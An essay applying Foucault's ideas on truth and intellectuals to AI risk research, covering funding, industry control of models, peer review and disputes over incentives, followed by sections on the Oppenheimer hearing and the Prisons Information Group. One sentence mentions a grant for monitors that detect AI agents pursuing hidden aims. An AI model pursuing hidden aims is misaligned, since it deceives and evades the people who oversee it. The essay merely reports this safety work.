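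It also gives people a way to resist an expert without disputing the facts. Ariano, in *Regimi di verità foucaultiani e atti linguistici austiniani* (2023), cites an interview in which Foucault described how homosexuals responded when doctors treated homosexuality as a medical condition and offered them hormones. They didn't dispute the science of hormones but drew their own conclusion from it, answering that they didn't want the doctors' hormones, and that if they did want any, it would be women's hormones, in order to become women.

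Ariano takes the example from a discussion of Lorenzini's 2023 book, which gives the two halves of Foucault's revision separate names. "Games of truth" are the rules for checking statements, and "regimes of truth" are the practices that lead people from "it is true" to "I submit". Ariano sees the appeal of this distinction, which protects Foucault from the charge of making truth itself a product of politics. But he worries that it separates knowledge from power, which Foucault had worked hard to join. Prisons and experts, on Foucault's account, helped to create categories such as "the delinquent", and such a category had to exist before anyone could submit to a truth about it.

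The objection is a good one, but it is stronger in some fields than in others. Tuberculosis was in people's lungs long before doctors had a test for it, so in the nurse's case the finding is easy to separate from the obligation. This is much harder to do when an examiner reports that a man is "dangerous". Courts asked for that category because they had to decide whom to confine, so the word already included part of the "therefore".

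## The political economy of truth and its five traits

Foucault thought every society had a regime of truth. In the same written answer, he described what was peculiar to "societies like ours", meaning the industrial countries of the 1970s, and called this the "political economy" of truth. Political economy is the old name for economics, and Foucault asked about truth what an economist might ask about grain: who produces it, who wants it, how it reaches people and who controls the supply.

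Foucault gave five traits in one long sentence, with no evidence and hardly any explanation. They are still factual claims about how modern societies handle knowledge, so they can be checked. Research on AI risk is a good test case because most of it is recent and some of its funders publish figures.

### Science as the model

Foucault wrote that truth in these societies is centred on the form of scientific discourse and the institutions that produce it. A claim gains standing when it looks like the result of research, with a method, some measurements and an author in a recognised post. People whose work falls short of science therefore tend to borrow its form, as the court psychiatrists did.

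AI risk claims mostly follow this pattern. People who want a government to worry about a particular model need test results, and people who worry about the distant future offer probabilities. Some writers multiply a small chance of human extinction by the huge number of people who might otherwise live, and the product outweighs any harm to people alive today. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) call this false precision. They point out that the odds of a coin come from repeated tosses, whereas a figure for the arrival of human-level AI comes from asking experts what they think. This is a fair criticism of the arithmetic, although it doesn't show that the danger is small. If they are right, such numbers are influential partly because they look like measurements, which is the effect Foucault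 described.

The institutions that produce scientific discourse have changed more than its form. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the university's yearly AI Index, attributes 87 of the notable AI models of 2025 to industry and one to academia, though its list is hand-picked rather than complete. These figures cover building models rather than studying their risks, but whoever builds a model decides who else may study it and how closely. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 models, which Stanford HAI says makes it harder for outsiders to reproduce results and check safety claims. A commentary from Fudan University adds that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers on what they disclose, fell from 58 to 40. A company can therefore present a risk claim in scientific form while withholding what other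 scientists would need to repeat the work.

Peer review covers only part of the field. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, partly because an earlier review had found that blogs, books and commentaries dominated the debate. They began with 233 search results and ended with 81 papers, and found many bold claims with little support in them. Their search terms included "existential risk" and "human extinction", so the result applies more to general arguments than to experiments on particular models.

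### Who asks, and who pays

The second trait is a constant economic and political demand for truth. Companies need knowledge to produce things, and governments need it to rule. Their demand also steers research, since scientists mostly work on questions that someone will pay them to answer.

Politicians now ask about AI much more often. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026) counts 5 witnesses at US congressional hearings on AI in 2017 and 102 in 2025. Industry's share of witnesses rose from 13% to 37%, making it the largest group, while academia's fell to 15%. The hearings dealt with AI in general, so only some of this testimony concerned risk.

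A few philanthropic funders provide much of the money for risk research outside companies and governments. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), compiled by Manifund, a charity that runs a grants website, gives rough estimates of what they spend on AI safety.

| Funder | What it is | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker, formerly Open Philanthropy | $409m | $1,000m |
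| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to major donors | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund based in Britain and Sweden | no figure | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Organises grants for a few wealthy donors | $35m | $64m |
| Seven smaller funders | | $32m | $138m |

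The rows add up to roughly $570 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion in 2026, with some double counting. Coefficient Giving, funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, accounts for more than 70% of the 2025 total and over half of the 2026 total. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) counts a slightly different set of grants and shows the same growth, from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025 and over $1 billion expected in 2026. Its main stated reason is that AI powerful enough to transform society may arrive within a few years. Much of the demand for this research therefore comes from a belief about AI that the research might confirm or correct.

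This is still a small part of the AI economy. US private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, according to Stanford HAI, or about $500 for every philanthropic dollar in the table for that year. The comparison is crude because investment pays for chips and buildings as well as research, and the table excludes companies' and governments' own spending on safety. But the gap is so wide that better figures would be unlikely to close it. Most of the economic demand is for knowledge of how to make AI more useful and profitable.

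The leading labs have also jointly funded a modest amount of outside research. *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from the labs' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, reports grants totaling a little over $5 million to 11 recipients. One recipient, Apollo Research, was to build monitors that detect AI agents pursuing hidden aims. The fund started with a little over $10 million, and Manifund thinks it is winding down.

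### How findings spread

The third trait Foucault lists is that people circulate and consume truth on an immense scale, through schools and the media. Most of them use knowledge they had no part in producing. He added that this circulation had "strict limitations" but did not say what they were.

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published the best-known claim about AI risk, a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The claim spread quickly, and Bareis and colleagues point out that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated it to the European Parliament that September. The statement contained no evidence, but it carried weight because well-known scientists and the heads of AI companies had signed it.

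Funders now pay for spreading ideas about AI safety as well as for research on it. Manifund reports that the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, funds people who make online content about AI safety. In September 2026 it said it would favour work on subjects such as the loss of human control over AI. BlueDot Impact, which began with courses on AI safety, had made 1,276 grants by November 2026, most of them that year. These programmes are small counterparts of the education and information systems Foucault had in mind.

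The limits are easier to identify for AI than they were in 1976. A newspaper can print the result of a test on an unreleased model, but neither its readers nor most scientists can repeat the test.

### Who controls production

The fourth trait is that a few great political and economic "apparatuses" control the production of truth. Foucault named the university, the army, writing and the media, and called their control "dominant if not exclusive". This control does not require anyone to dictate conclusions, because a few large organisations hold most of the equipment, jobs and channels, and other people have to work through them.

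The army and the university are both still involved in AI research. DARPA, the US military's research agency, and the National Science Foundation run a joint programme that offers university teams about $1.5 million each for work on understanding and controlling AI. But Foucault would have to add to his list companies, which own the most capable models, and philanthropies, which pay many of the outside researchers who study them.

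Few people decide where the philanthropic money goes. The 13 funders in Manifund's table have the equivalent of about 140 full-time staff working on AI safety. According to a recruiting post for Coefficient Giving, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Coefficient Giving says that a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute meant to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety.

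There are good reasons for speed if the danger is near. Grantmakers influence which questions get staff and computing power, though none of this suggests that they tell researchers what to find. If a small group of people with similar views thinks a question is unimportant, it may go unstudied for years.

The Stanford count of notable models, 87 from industry and one from academia, uses data from Epoch AI, a research nonprofit. Coefficient Giving, which calls Epoch AI "a public source of truth" about where AI is heading, is giving it $68 million over three years, and Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million of general support from Coefficient in October 2026 alone. So one philanthropy largely pays for the data a university uses to measure how far companies dominate AI. Many people who never deal with Coefficient depend on its decision to keep paying, though the data may be excellent and it's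 hard to see why Coefficient would want this count to be wrong.

Funders can also penalise people for what they say. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommended grant from a researcher over public statements that it called objectionable and contrary to its values. A funder is entitled to do this, but the fund was penalising the values in the statements and did not say that the researcher's work was mistaken.

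The Next Web argues that safety funding depends on "the same handful of companies" whether it comes from founders, employees or corporate budgets. That is a little too strong for 2026. Astralis, for example, takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, and Moskovitz made a fortune at Facebook years before its parent company, Meta, became a leading developer of AI models. The argument will be stronger if the labs' staff become the main donors. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reports an estimate that Anthropic and OpenAI's planned stock-market listings could create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. It expects Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main channels for this money.

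Coefficient has tried to limit one conflict of interest. It announced in October 2026 that when it invests in AI or biosecurity companies, it will by default donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in companies its policy work could affect. The policy does not change where its donors' money comes from.

### Does money inflate the risk or hide it?

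The last trait is that truth is the object of political debate and social struggle. People who argue about AI risk dispute both the facts and who should count as an authority. They also accuse each other of being motivated by money, though they disagree about which views the money favors.

One side thinks money leads people to exaggerate extreme risks. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, compares AI companies with the tobacco industry. In December 1953, American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer evidence about smoking by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives do the reverse and draw attention to catastrophes that haven't happened, which makes present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look minor and suggests that only the companies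 can control what they have built. Loi and colleagues add that investors have no financial reason to fear talk of superintelligence, because either people keep control of AI and the profits are safe, or they lose control and nobody is left to care about profits.

Many safety advocates think money has the opposite effect. A lab that finds a dangerous ability in its new model may have to delay the launch and pay for safeguards while a competitor takes its customers. This gives it reasons to test lightly, interpret doubtful results generously and publish little. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Semafor that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves". The Survival and Flourishing Fund has offered a prize of $5–20 million for starting independently supervised inspections between labs, which suggests it doesn't think the labs' own reports are enough.

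Kayser-Bril's history gives some support to this second account. As he says, tobacco companies sowed doubt about the harm their products did, and the nuclear industry always played down the risk of accidents. If most industries understate danger, the claim that AI companies overstate it needs strong evidence.

Kayser-Bril's evidence is mainly a sequence of events. An American government document from 2016 and a European one from 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. Open letters about such risks appeared in 2023, von der Leyen repeated the warning and praised voluntary rules, and some months later she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. But ChatGPT was also released between 2021 and 2023, which gave officials an independent reason to change their minds. The worry also predates the threat of regulation, since Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat"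 in 2014. Kayser-Bril's best point is that Musk and other executives called for a pause on new models in March 2023 but did not pause. This suggests that they were not serious, though serious executives would also have continued if none of them wanted to be the only one to stop.

California's SB 1047 is harder for him to explain. The Center for AI Safety helped draft the bill, which would have required safety tests and made companies liable for certain catastrophic harms. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. Because extreme-risk arguments led to a bill that large companies fought, the case counts against the idea that such arguments reliably protect the industry. It is still consistent with the narrower idea that executives like to talk about extreme risk as long as the talk does not lead to binding rules.

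Both accounts could be right about the same company, because they concern different statements. Saying that AI might one day end civilisation advertises the product's power and does the company almost no harm. The company could be harmed a great deal, however, by saying that a model due for release next month can help someone make a virus. The argument from Loi and colleagues holds only for the first statement. Other groups have incentives too, since safety nonprofits raise money from donors who fear catastrophe, and groups that campaign about present harms depend on donors who care about those harms.

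Better evidence would come from comparing what people claim when their incentives differ. Outsiders could test the same models as the labs, with the same access and an agreed method. If the labs regularly reported less danger than the outsiders, that would support the safety advocates, and if they reported more, it would support Kayser-Bril. Researchers could also check whether executives' warnings become more frequent when lawmakers debate rules on present harms, and whether companies then lobby for or against rules on the extreme risks they describe.

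Internal documents would be even more direct evidence. Lawsuits eventually forced tobacco companies to release theirs, so historians can compare what executives knew with what they told the public. A lab's private estimates might be higher or lower than its public ones. The AlgorithmWatch articles contain no such comparison, and the safety advocates' case also rests largely on companies' incentives. For now, knowing who paid for a claim is a reason to check it more carefully, but we can't tell from the funding alone whether the claim is wrong or in which direction.

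### Weir's four types of truth

Weir has a more basic objection to the five traits. She thinks Foucault treated all modern truth as scientific or nearly so, and assumed that it always strengthens power. She distinguishes four types, partly by what counts as the opposite of truth in each:

- Veridical truth belongs to the sciences. Its opposite is error, which scientists keep looking for in their own work.
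- Symbolic truth belongs to religion, politics and law. It represents something nobody can observe directly, such as God's will or "the people" in a democracy, and its opposite is disorder or incoherence.
- Governmental truth belongs to fields such as economics and psychiatry, which authorities use to manage people. It mixes the first two, because experts claim to describe what is already there and also help to create it by describing it.
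- Mundane truth is everyday honesty, and its opposite is lying. Someone who forgets to buy milk has made a mistake, but nobody would call it a lie.

Her main example is the American campaign for "intelligent design", the claim that an intelligent cause explains some features of living things better than natural selection does. The Discovery Institute, which led the campaign, presented this as science and wanted schools to teach it. In Dover, Pennsylvania, the school board told teachers to read students a statement about it before lessons on evolution. Parents sued, and in 2005 a federal court ruled that intelligent design was religious, so making schools teach it violated the US Constitution.

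Weir sees this as an attempt to have symbolic truth take over the domain of veridical truth. Nobody can observe the designer, who is present only in the institute's account. The institute also wanted to repair a moral order that it believed science had damaged, which correcting a laboratory error would not do.

The case shows that modern societies have more than one kind of truth. But it also supports Foucault, because the campaigners badly wanted the label of science, and the court based its decision largely on whether they deserved it. Foucault had written that truth was "centred on" science, which leaves room for other kinds. He made this explicit in his 1981 lectures, which were published long after Weir wrote. Prozorov (2019), in *Why is There Truth?*, explains that in them Foucault described many "games of truth", some of which make no claim to be scientific, and regarded science's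 high position in the West as a historical accident.

Weir's types are useful for discussing AI because they separate disputes that people often confuse. Whether a model can break into a bank's computers is a veridical question, and a test can show that an answer is wrong. Whether a company's label of "high risk" fits the model is closer to governmental truth, since the company drew up the category. Campaigners who speak for "humanity" make a symbolic claim, because humanity has never appointed anyone to represent it. Kayser-Bril makes a mundane claim when he accuses executives of duplicity. He might be right that an executive who warns of extinction doesn't believe it, but the warning can still be correct.

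### The post-truth objection

In 1976 French viewers had three television channels, all of them public, so it was reasonable to say that a few great institutions controlled the spread of knowledge. Today anyone can publish, platforms promote whatever holds attention, and many people distrust experts because they are experts. The media scholar Jayson Harsin argued in 2015 that the regime Foucault described, in which science, media and politics were closely linked, had given way to a "regime of post-truth" with many competing markets for belief. Some critics blame Foucault for helping to bring this change about.

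Prozorov defends Foucault in a similar way to Lorenzini, arguing that Foucault never denied that truths exist or treated them as mere tools of power. Prozorov adds that Foucault said only that a particular body of knowledge need not have arisen, which is different from calling it an opinion.

Prozorov also argues that the conflict between truth and democracy is much older than the internet. In lectures from 1983, Foucault discussed ancient Athens, where every citizen had an equal right to speak but only some of them told the truth. Democracy needs those people, yet it lets everyone else contradict them. Prozorov thinks nobody can end this conflict by restoring the authority of experts, which was never secure. But he also warns against treating all opinions as equal. If no opinion is better than another, there is no reason to prefer a critic's view to the government's, and the government can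 use the police to enforce its own.

This is a good answer to people who blame Foucault, but it is a much weaker defense of his description of who controls truth, because an old conflict can still take a new form when millions of people gain the means to publish.

For AI risk, the post-truth objection is right about how claims spread but mostly wrong about how people produce them. Blogs and open letters reach governments without passing through a university press or a newspaper editor. But a few companies own the most capable models, and a few funders pay for much of the independent research. Someone who distrusts a lab's test can tell a very large audience, but needs access to the model to run a better one.

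## Universal and specific intellectuals

The people best placed to dispute an expert finding often work in the institution that produced it or a similar one, which gives them the access they need. Foucault built his account of the modern intellectual around these people. He used the word "intellectual" in a political sense, for someone who brings knowledge and competence into political struggles. A physicist becomes an intellectual in this sense if she uses what she knows to oppose a new weapon, but not by doing physics alone. Some computer scientists have more recently taken on this role by warning about AI.

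### From the jurist to the expert

In Foucault's history, the universal intellectual descends from the man of law. The great political struggles of the eighteenth century were about law, rights and constitutions. Their leaders appealed to an ideal justice, valid for everyone, against despots and the rich, and if necessary against the legal profession.

Voltaire was Foucault's prototype of the universal intellectual. In 1762 a court in Toulouse convicted Jean Calas, a Protestant merchant, of murdering his son, who had probably killed himself, and had Calas executed. Voltaire held no office that gave him a say in the case, but he campaigned in the name of reason and tolerance until royal judges cleared Calas's name in 1765.

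Foucault thought the great writer, whose values all readers could recognise as their own, filled this role most fully. His example was the novelist Émile Zola, who published an open letter in January 1898 accusing the French army of protecting the wrongful treason conviction of Alfred Dreyfus, a Jewish officer. The left later had its own version, which Foucault traced to a "faded" Marxism. In Marxist theory the working class carries the interests of all humanity without being fully aware of it, and the left-wing intellectual claimed to put those interests into words.

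The specific intellectual developed from the scientific expert. Foucault first saw this figure in Charles Darwin, or rather in the later evolutionists, who entered politics relying on one "local" scientific truth. He called the effects of evolutionary theory on criminology, psychiatry and eugenics "highly ambiguous". Physicists joined the political debate around 1900. After the Second World War, when economies and armies had come to depend on science, a handful of experts gained powers that could benefit life or destroy it, and Foucault called the new figure a "strategist of life and death".

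This very quick history understates how much the two types overlapped, as the Dreyfus affair shows. Foucault noticed part of the overlap himself, remarking that Zola weighed down his writing with theories of disease and evolution that he understood poorly. Zola made Dreyfus's conviction a national scandal, but experts also worked on the case directly. Alphonse Bertillon, a police specialist, had used a calculation of probabilities to argue that Dreyfus wrote the incriminating document. In 1904 three mathematicians, including Henri Poincaré, told France's highest court of appeal that the calculation was worthless, and the court cleared Dreyfus two years later. Foucault thought the specific intellectual became prominent only with the atomic scientists, but he gave the figure a minor role from about the end of the nineteenth century, and Poincaré fits that description.

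Foucault thought that by 1976 the great writer was disappearing. People had once called only writers intellectuals, and had regarded magistrates, teachers and technicians as competent servants of the state or of capital. Once the work of these professionals became political, they could form alliances across professions. A psychiatrist could ally with a magistrate, for example, or a laboratory technician with a sociologist. Universities became more important because nearly all these professionals had attended one. Foucault interpreted the literary theory of the 1960s as the writers' "swansong". He thought their need to borrow scientific credentials from linguistics proved that they were no longer at the centre.

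He also thought that specialists had moved closer to ordinary people. They now dealt with practical matters such as housing and hospitals, and often faced the same opponents as workers, including multinational companies, property speculators and the police.

### Class, work and truth

Foucault described the intellectual's position as specific in three ways, and a case he knew well illustrates all three. In December 1971, after a revolt at the prison in Toul, in eastern France, its psychiatrist, Édith Rose, publicly described what she had seen there, including prisoners whom staff had kept strapped down for days.

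One part of this specificity is class position. Rose was a salaried professional whose interests differed from those of her patients and of the people who ran the state. Foucault's examples were the middle-class intellectual in the service of capitalism and the "organic" intellectual of the working class. The Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci used the term "organic" for a thinker who belongs to a class and helps to organise it.

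Another part is the intellectual's conditions of life and work. Working in the prison gave Rose her patients and let her see how guards treated them. The prison also made demands on her, which she could submit to or resist.

The remaining part is Rose's place in what Foucault called the politics of truth. Officials heard a prisoner's statement that the straps had injured him as a complaint from a criminal, but they had to answer the same statement from Rose as a medical observation.

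Foucault thought this last part allowed a local fight to have general effects. If prison doctors win a pay rise, the result matters to hardly anyone else. But suppose they establish that a medical examination, rather than the governor's report, will settle whether restraints have injured a prisoner. They have then changed a rule for separating true statements from false ones, which is a small part of the regime of truth, and a lawyer acting for a patient in an asylum can argue for the same rule there.

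Foucault claimed only that local struggles *can* have such effects. His account also leaves out that a doctor who wins because she is a doctor confirms that her word counts for more than her patient's. She may therefore improve the prisoners' treatment without improving their standing as witnesses.

Foucault answered three arguments for ignoring specialists in politics. The first was that technical questions do not concern the masses. He replied that the masses already know about these questions and are involved in them anyway. The second was that specialists serve the state or capital. He agreed, but thought this showed how strategic their position was. The third was that specialists spread a scientific ideology. He replied that this was not always true and mattered less than the effects of true discourse.

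Foucault saw dangers in the role of the specific intellectual. Specialists may never get beyond the urgent demands of their own sector. The political parties or unions that control a local struggle may manipulate them. Without a wider strategy or outside support, they may be unable to develop the struggle, and only a few small groups may follow them. He still thought the role worth keeping, and cited the important results that local struggles had achieved in psychiatry.

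Levine uses a 1981 interview to make a practical argument for Foucault's preference for the specific intellectual. In the interview, Foucault observed that reforms do not exist apart from the people who carry them out. A parliament can abolish a punishment, but prison guards and governors decide what happens in the cells. Levine concludes that Foucault's strategy was to change the assumptions of such people instead of telling the public that society was bad.

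### The Oppenheimer case

Foucault illustrated the shift from the universal to the specific intellectual with J. Robert Oppenheimer, the American physicist who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, where scientists designed the first atomic bombs. Oppenheimer could intervene in politics because he had a direct connection to one science and its institutions. But nuclear weapons threatened the whole human race, so he could also speak on everyone's behalf. Foucault thought Oppenheimer was the first intellectual whom political powers hounded for the knowledge he had, and no longer for his general discourse. Readers can check this claim against the records of the case.

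After the war Oppenheimer chaired the scientific advisers to the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons. In October 1949, shortly after the first Soviet atomic test, his committee advised against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, for technical, strategic, political and moral reasons. In January 1950 President Truman ordered the work to continue.

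*In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, an online history of the case, lists other positions that made him enemies. He supported international control of atomic energy, and he annoyed the Air Force by contributing to studies that favoured smaller battlefield weapons and better air defences over relying solely on large bombs. He had also humiliated Lewis Strauss, a commissioner, at a congressional hearing in 1949. Strauss became the Commission's chairman in 1953. That November William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent, and President Eisenhower cut off Oppenheimer's access to secrets.

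Kenneth Nichols, the Commission's general manager, set out the charges in a letter dated 23 December, *K. D. Nichols, General Manager, AEC, to J. R. Oppenheimer* (1953). Most concerned Oppenheimer's ties to communist friends, relatives and organisations before 1943. Nichols even listed a subscription to a communist newspaper.

A more serious charge concerned Haakon Chevalier, a friend who had passed on a Soviet request for information in late 1942 or early 1943. Oppenheimer had refused, but he waited months to report the approach and then gave a false account of it to protect Chevalier. Finally, Nichols alleged that Oppenheimer had opposed the hydrogen bomb even after Truman's decision, had persuaded other outstanding scientists not to work on it and had slowed its development.

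A three-man board chaired by Gordon Gray, a university president, heard 40 witnesses between 12 April and 6 May 1954. According to the online history, Strauss chose the board members himself, and they spent a week studying the files with the Commission's lawyer, Roger Robb, without Oppenheimer's lawyers present. The FBI bugged Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers and passed on at least 273 reports in the first half of 1954. The Commission refused to share documents with the defence, and Robb then produced them by surprise during cross-examination. Lloyd Garrison, who led the defence, had at first chosen not to apply for a security clearance. When he asked for one in late March, Nichols said there was too little time, although Robb's had taken eight days.

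The board found that Oppenheimer was loyal and unusually good at keeping secrets, and that he had neither openly opposed the hydrogen bomb after Truman's decision nor refused to cooperate. It still voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because he had lacked enthusiasm. *The Atom*, Time's report that year, quotes the board's finding that his earlier opposition was widely known and that, because he never announced a change of mind, it "undoubtedly had an adverse effect on recruitment of scientists".

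Garrison asked how any scientist could risk advising the government if a security board might later measure his enthusiasm for an official programme. The Commission then released the 992-page transcript of the hearing. The Federation of American Scientists, a group founded by atomic scientists, pointed out in its newsletter that the board had assured witnesses that the Commission would not take the initiative in publishing anything.

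On 29 June, the day before the clearance was due to expire, the commissioners voted four to one against Oppenheimer. The majority (Atomic Energy Commission, 1954) based its opinion on defects of "character", chiefly the false story about Chevalier and several contradictions in Oppenheimer's testimony, and on his continued meetings with communists. Commissioner Murray (1954) reached the same result by his own reasoning, but went further and called Oppenheimer disloyal.

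The dissenter was the physicist Henry Smyth. In *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, Smyth (1954) called the lie about Chevalier inexcusable but noted that it was eleven years old and that Oppenheimer had done nothing like it since. He thought the rest of the evidence was thin.

Jennifer Granholm, the US energy secretary, annulled the decision on 16 December 2022. In her *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (2022), she described a "flawed process" that had broken the Commission's own regulations. Her order withdrew the official verdict without ruling on whether Oppenheimer had deserved a clearance.

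### Was he pursued for his knowledge?

Foucault's claim depends on what "knowledge" means. "Secrets" seems too narrow a meaning, although the Commission was officially deciding who could see them. Investigators had watched Oppenheimer for much of eleven years, and Smyth found no indication in the whole record that he had ever revealed a secret. Revoking his clearance did nothing about the secrets he already knew. Garrison had proposed that the Commission restore the clearance and not consult Oppenheimer until it expired. Strauss and Nichols refused, which is hard to understand if they were worried only about leaks.

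Oppenheimer's general political opinions explain part of the case, which counts against Foucault's interpretation. Nichols's list of petitions, committees and left-wing friends could have been drawn up against a writer of the period. But the authorities had known about most of it when the Commission cleared Oppenheimer in 1947. The commissioners answered that the hearing had brought out new facts, and that his early communist associations were not in themselves a controlling reason for the decision against him.

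The hydrogen bomb explains the timing better. The majority denied that either the Commission or the Gray Board had given weight to Oppenheimer's opinions in the 1949 debate. That denial is hard to reconcile with the board's own finding that the project would have gone faster with his enthusiastic support. Smyth considered the allegations about the bomb the most important in Nichols's letter and found that the evidence did not support them at all.

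If "knowledge" means expertise, Foucault was largely right. Oppenheimer's opposition to the hydrogen bomb could make it harder to hire physicists, because they trusted his judgement of what was feasible and worth doing. A bishop's condemnation would not have had that effect.

But Oppenheimer did not oppose the hydrogen bomb on technical grounds alone, and Nichols listed his moral grounds first. Oppenheimer was a threat because he combined a general argument about what the country should do with a physicist's authority, and Foucault had described the atomic scientist as combining the two. Foucault's contrast between persecution for knowledge and persecution for general discourse therefore doesn't fit this case, which involved both. Personal dislike of Oppenheimer also played a part, as did fear of Senator Joseph McCarthy, who was hunting for communists in the government, and the contrast covers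 neither. Foucault's claim that this was the first time an intellectual was persecuted for his knowledge is also doubtful, since the Roman Inquisition tried Galileo in 1633 for defending a particular theory of astronomy.

Foucault's other idea, that a regime of truth gives some speakers a special status, fits the case better. In July 1953 Oppenheimer complained in *Foreign Affairs* that secrecy made public debate about nuclear weapons impossible, because no responsible person would offer an opinion while believing that somebody else knew the truth. He criticised two former leaders of the bomb project for speaking about Soviet weapons without access to the current evidence. A year later the Commission took away his access too. He could still give his opinion, but anyone could dismiss it by pointing out that he had not seen the files.

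According to Physics World's *What the movie Oppenheimer can teach today's politicians about scientific advice*, Robb insisted that scientists should develop tools and politicians should use them. The sociologist Charles Thorpe argued in a 2006 biography that the hearing taught scientists to accept this arrangement. The lesson, as a review in the history magazine Distillations summarises it, was to be technical experts and leave large moral and political questions alone.

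In *Oppenheimer*, another review of the biography, Watkins (2007) connects the book to Foucault and describes the specific intellectual's discourse as specialised and "limiting". This description makes the figure sound closer to Robb's ideal than it was. Robb wanted an expert who only answers the question, whereas Foucault's specific intellectual uses the same expertise to take a side.

### The Prisons Information Group

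Foucault tried a different way of using his position before he described the specific intellectual in print. In February 1971 he announced the formation of the Groupe d'information sur les prisons (Prisons Information Group) with the historian Pierre Vidal-Naquet and Jean-Marie Domenach, who edited the journal *Esprit*. The group wanted to find out what happened inside prisons and publish the answers in the prisoners' own words, and it did not propose a reform of the prisons.

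The group's main tool was a questionnaire about everyday matters such as food, letters, visits, work, medical care and punishments. The authorities would not have let the group survey prisoners, so members approached families queuing outside on visiting days, and relatives helped get the forms in and out. The first pamphlet, on twenty prisons, appeared in 1971 and contained prisoners' answers and accounts. That summer the government began allowing prisoners to read daily newspapers, which had been one of the demands. The group dissolved itself at the end of 1972, when an organisation run by former prisoners took over.

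Deleuze and Foucault explained the reasoning behind this method in *Intellectuals and Power*, their 1972 conversation. Foucault said that intellectuals had recently discovered that the masses did not need them to know things. People in prison understood their situation perfectly well and could describe it better than any theorist, but a system of power blocked and discredited what they said. Intellectuals were themselves part of that system, and so was the belief that they served as everyone's conscience. Foucault concluded that intellectuals should struggle against the forms of power that worked through them, especially in matters of "knowledge" and "truth".

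Deleuze compared a theory to a toolbox, which is worthless if nobody can use it. He credited Foucault with being the first to teach "the indignity of speaking for others". The objection is partly about respect, but Deleuze also thought that reforms designed by representatives only help power to rearrange itself, whereas even a small demand from prisoners could upset the government's plans.

Foucault agreed that what prisoners said mattered more than theories about crime. He repeated a former prisoner's story of being made to eat stale bread as a punishment when she was forty. Such details needed no interpreter, but the prison administration kept them secret. Foucault thought that publicly naming who had done what was already a way of fighting back. He thought the same of prison doctors speaking out, as Rose had done a few months earlier.

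The two men left open the large problem of how to link separate struggles. By Foucault's figure, only about 100,000 people passed through French prisons in a year, so a campaign on their behalf needed allies. Deleuze rejected a central organisation because it would bring back leaders who spoke for everybody else. He wanted "lateral connections" instead, but admitted that these were difficult to create.

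Four years later Foucault gave the prison campaign as his example of what can go wrong. He wrote that it had developed in isolation, among social workers and former prisoners, and had lost touch with forces that could have helped it grow. It had also let in what he called a naive and archaic ideology, borrowed from nineteenth-century anarchists, in which the criminal was both an innocent victim and a pure rebel. Most people had good reason to reject this view, and because they had also learned to fear criminals, they put up with stronger police and courts.

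This verdict is hard to reconcile with what he had said in 1972, when he welcomed the prisoners' own theory of prison and justice and treated the lack of a single overall theory as normal. By 1976 he was complaining about the lack of a common strategy and calling the campaign's ideas naive. He may well have been right, but he was judging the campaign by his own standards, which is difficult to combine with the idea that an intellectual merely helps other people to be heard.

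### Spivak on the invisible intellectual

The literary theorist Gayatri Chakravorty Spivak attacked the 1972 conversation between Foucault and Deleuze in her essay *Can the Subaltern Speak?* (1988). "Subaltern" is Gramsci's word for people with too little power to reach the institutions where others would hear them. Spivak argued that when Foucault and Deleuze announced the end of representation, they made their own role invisible.

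Spivak relied on a distinction between two German words used by Karl Marx, both translated into English as "represent". *Vertreten* means to act for someone, as a member of parliament does, and *darstellen* means to portray someone, as a painter does. Foucault and Deleuze no longer claimed to act for prisoners and workers, but they still portrayed them as people who know exactly what is happening to them and can say so clearly. This is a substantial claim about other people, and she thought it also flattered the intellectuals, who could now appear to have no interests or influence of their own.

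She also objected that the two men spoke of "the workers' struggle" as if it were the same everywhere, and ignored what colonial rule and the global division of labour had done to people outside Europe. Her best-known example is Bhuvaneswari Bhaduri, a young woman who killed herself in Calcutta in 1926. Bhaduri belonged to a group fighting for Indian independence and could not bring herself to carry out an assassination. She knew people would assume an illicit pregnancy, so she waited until she was menstruating. Her family still came to attribute her death to forbidden love. She had made her message as clear as she could, but it failed because the people around her already had an explanation for the suicides of young women.

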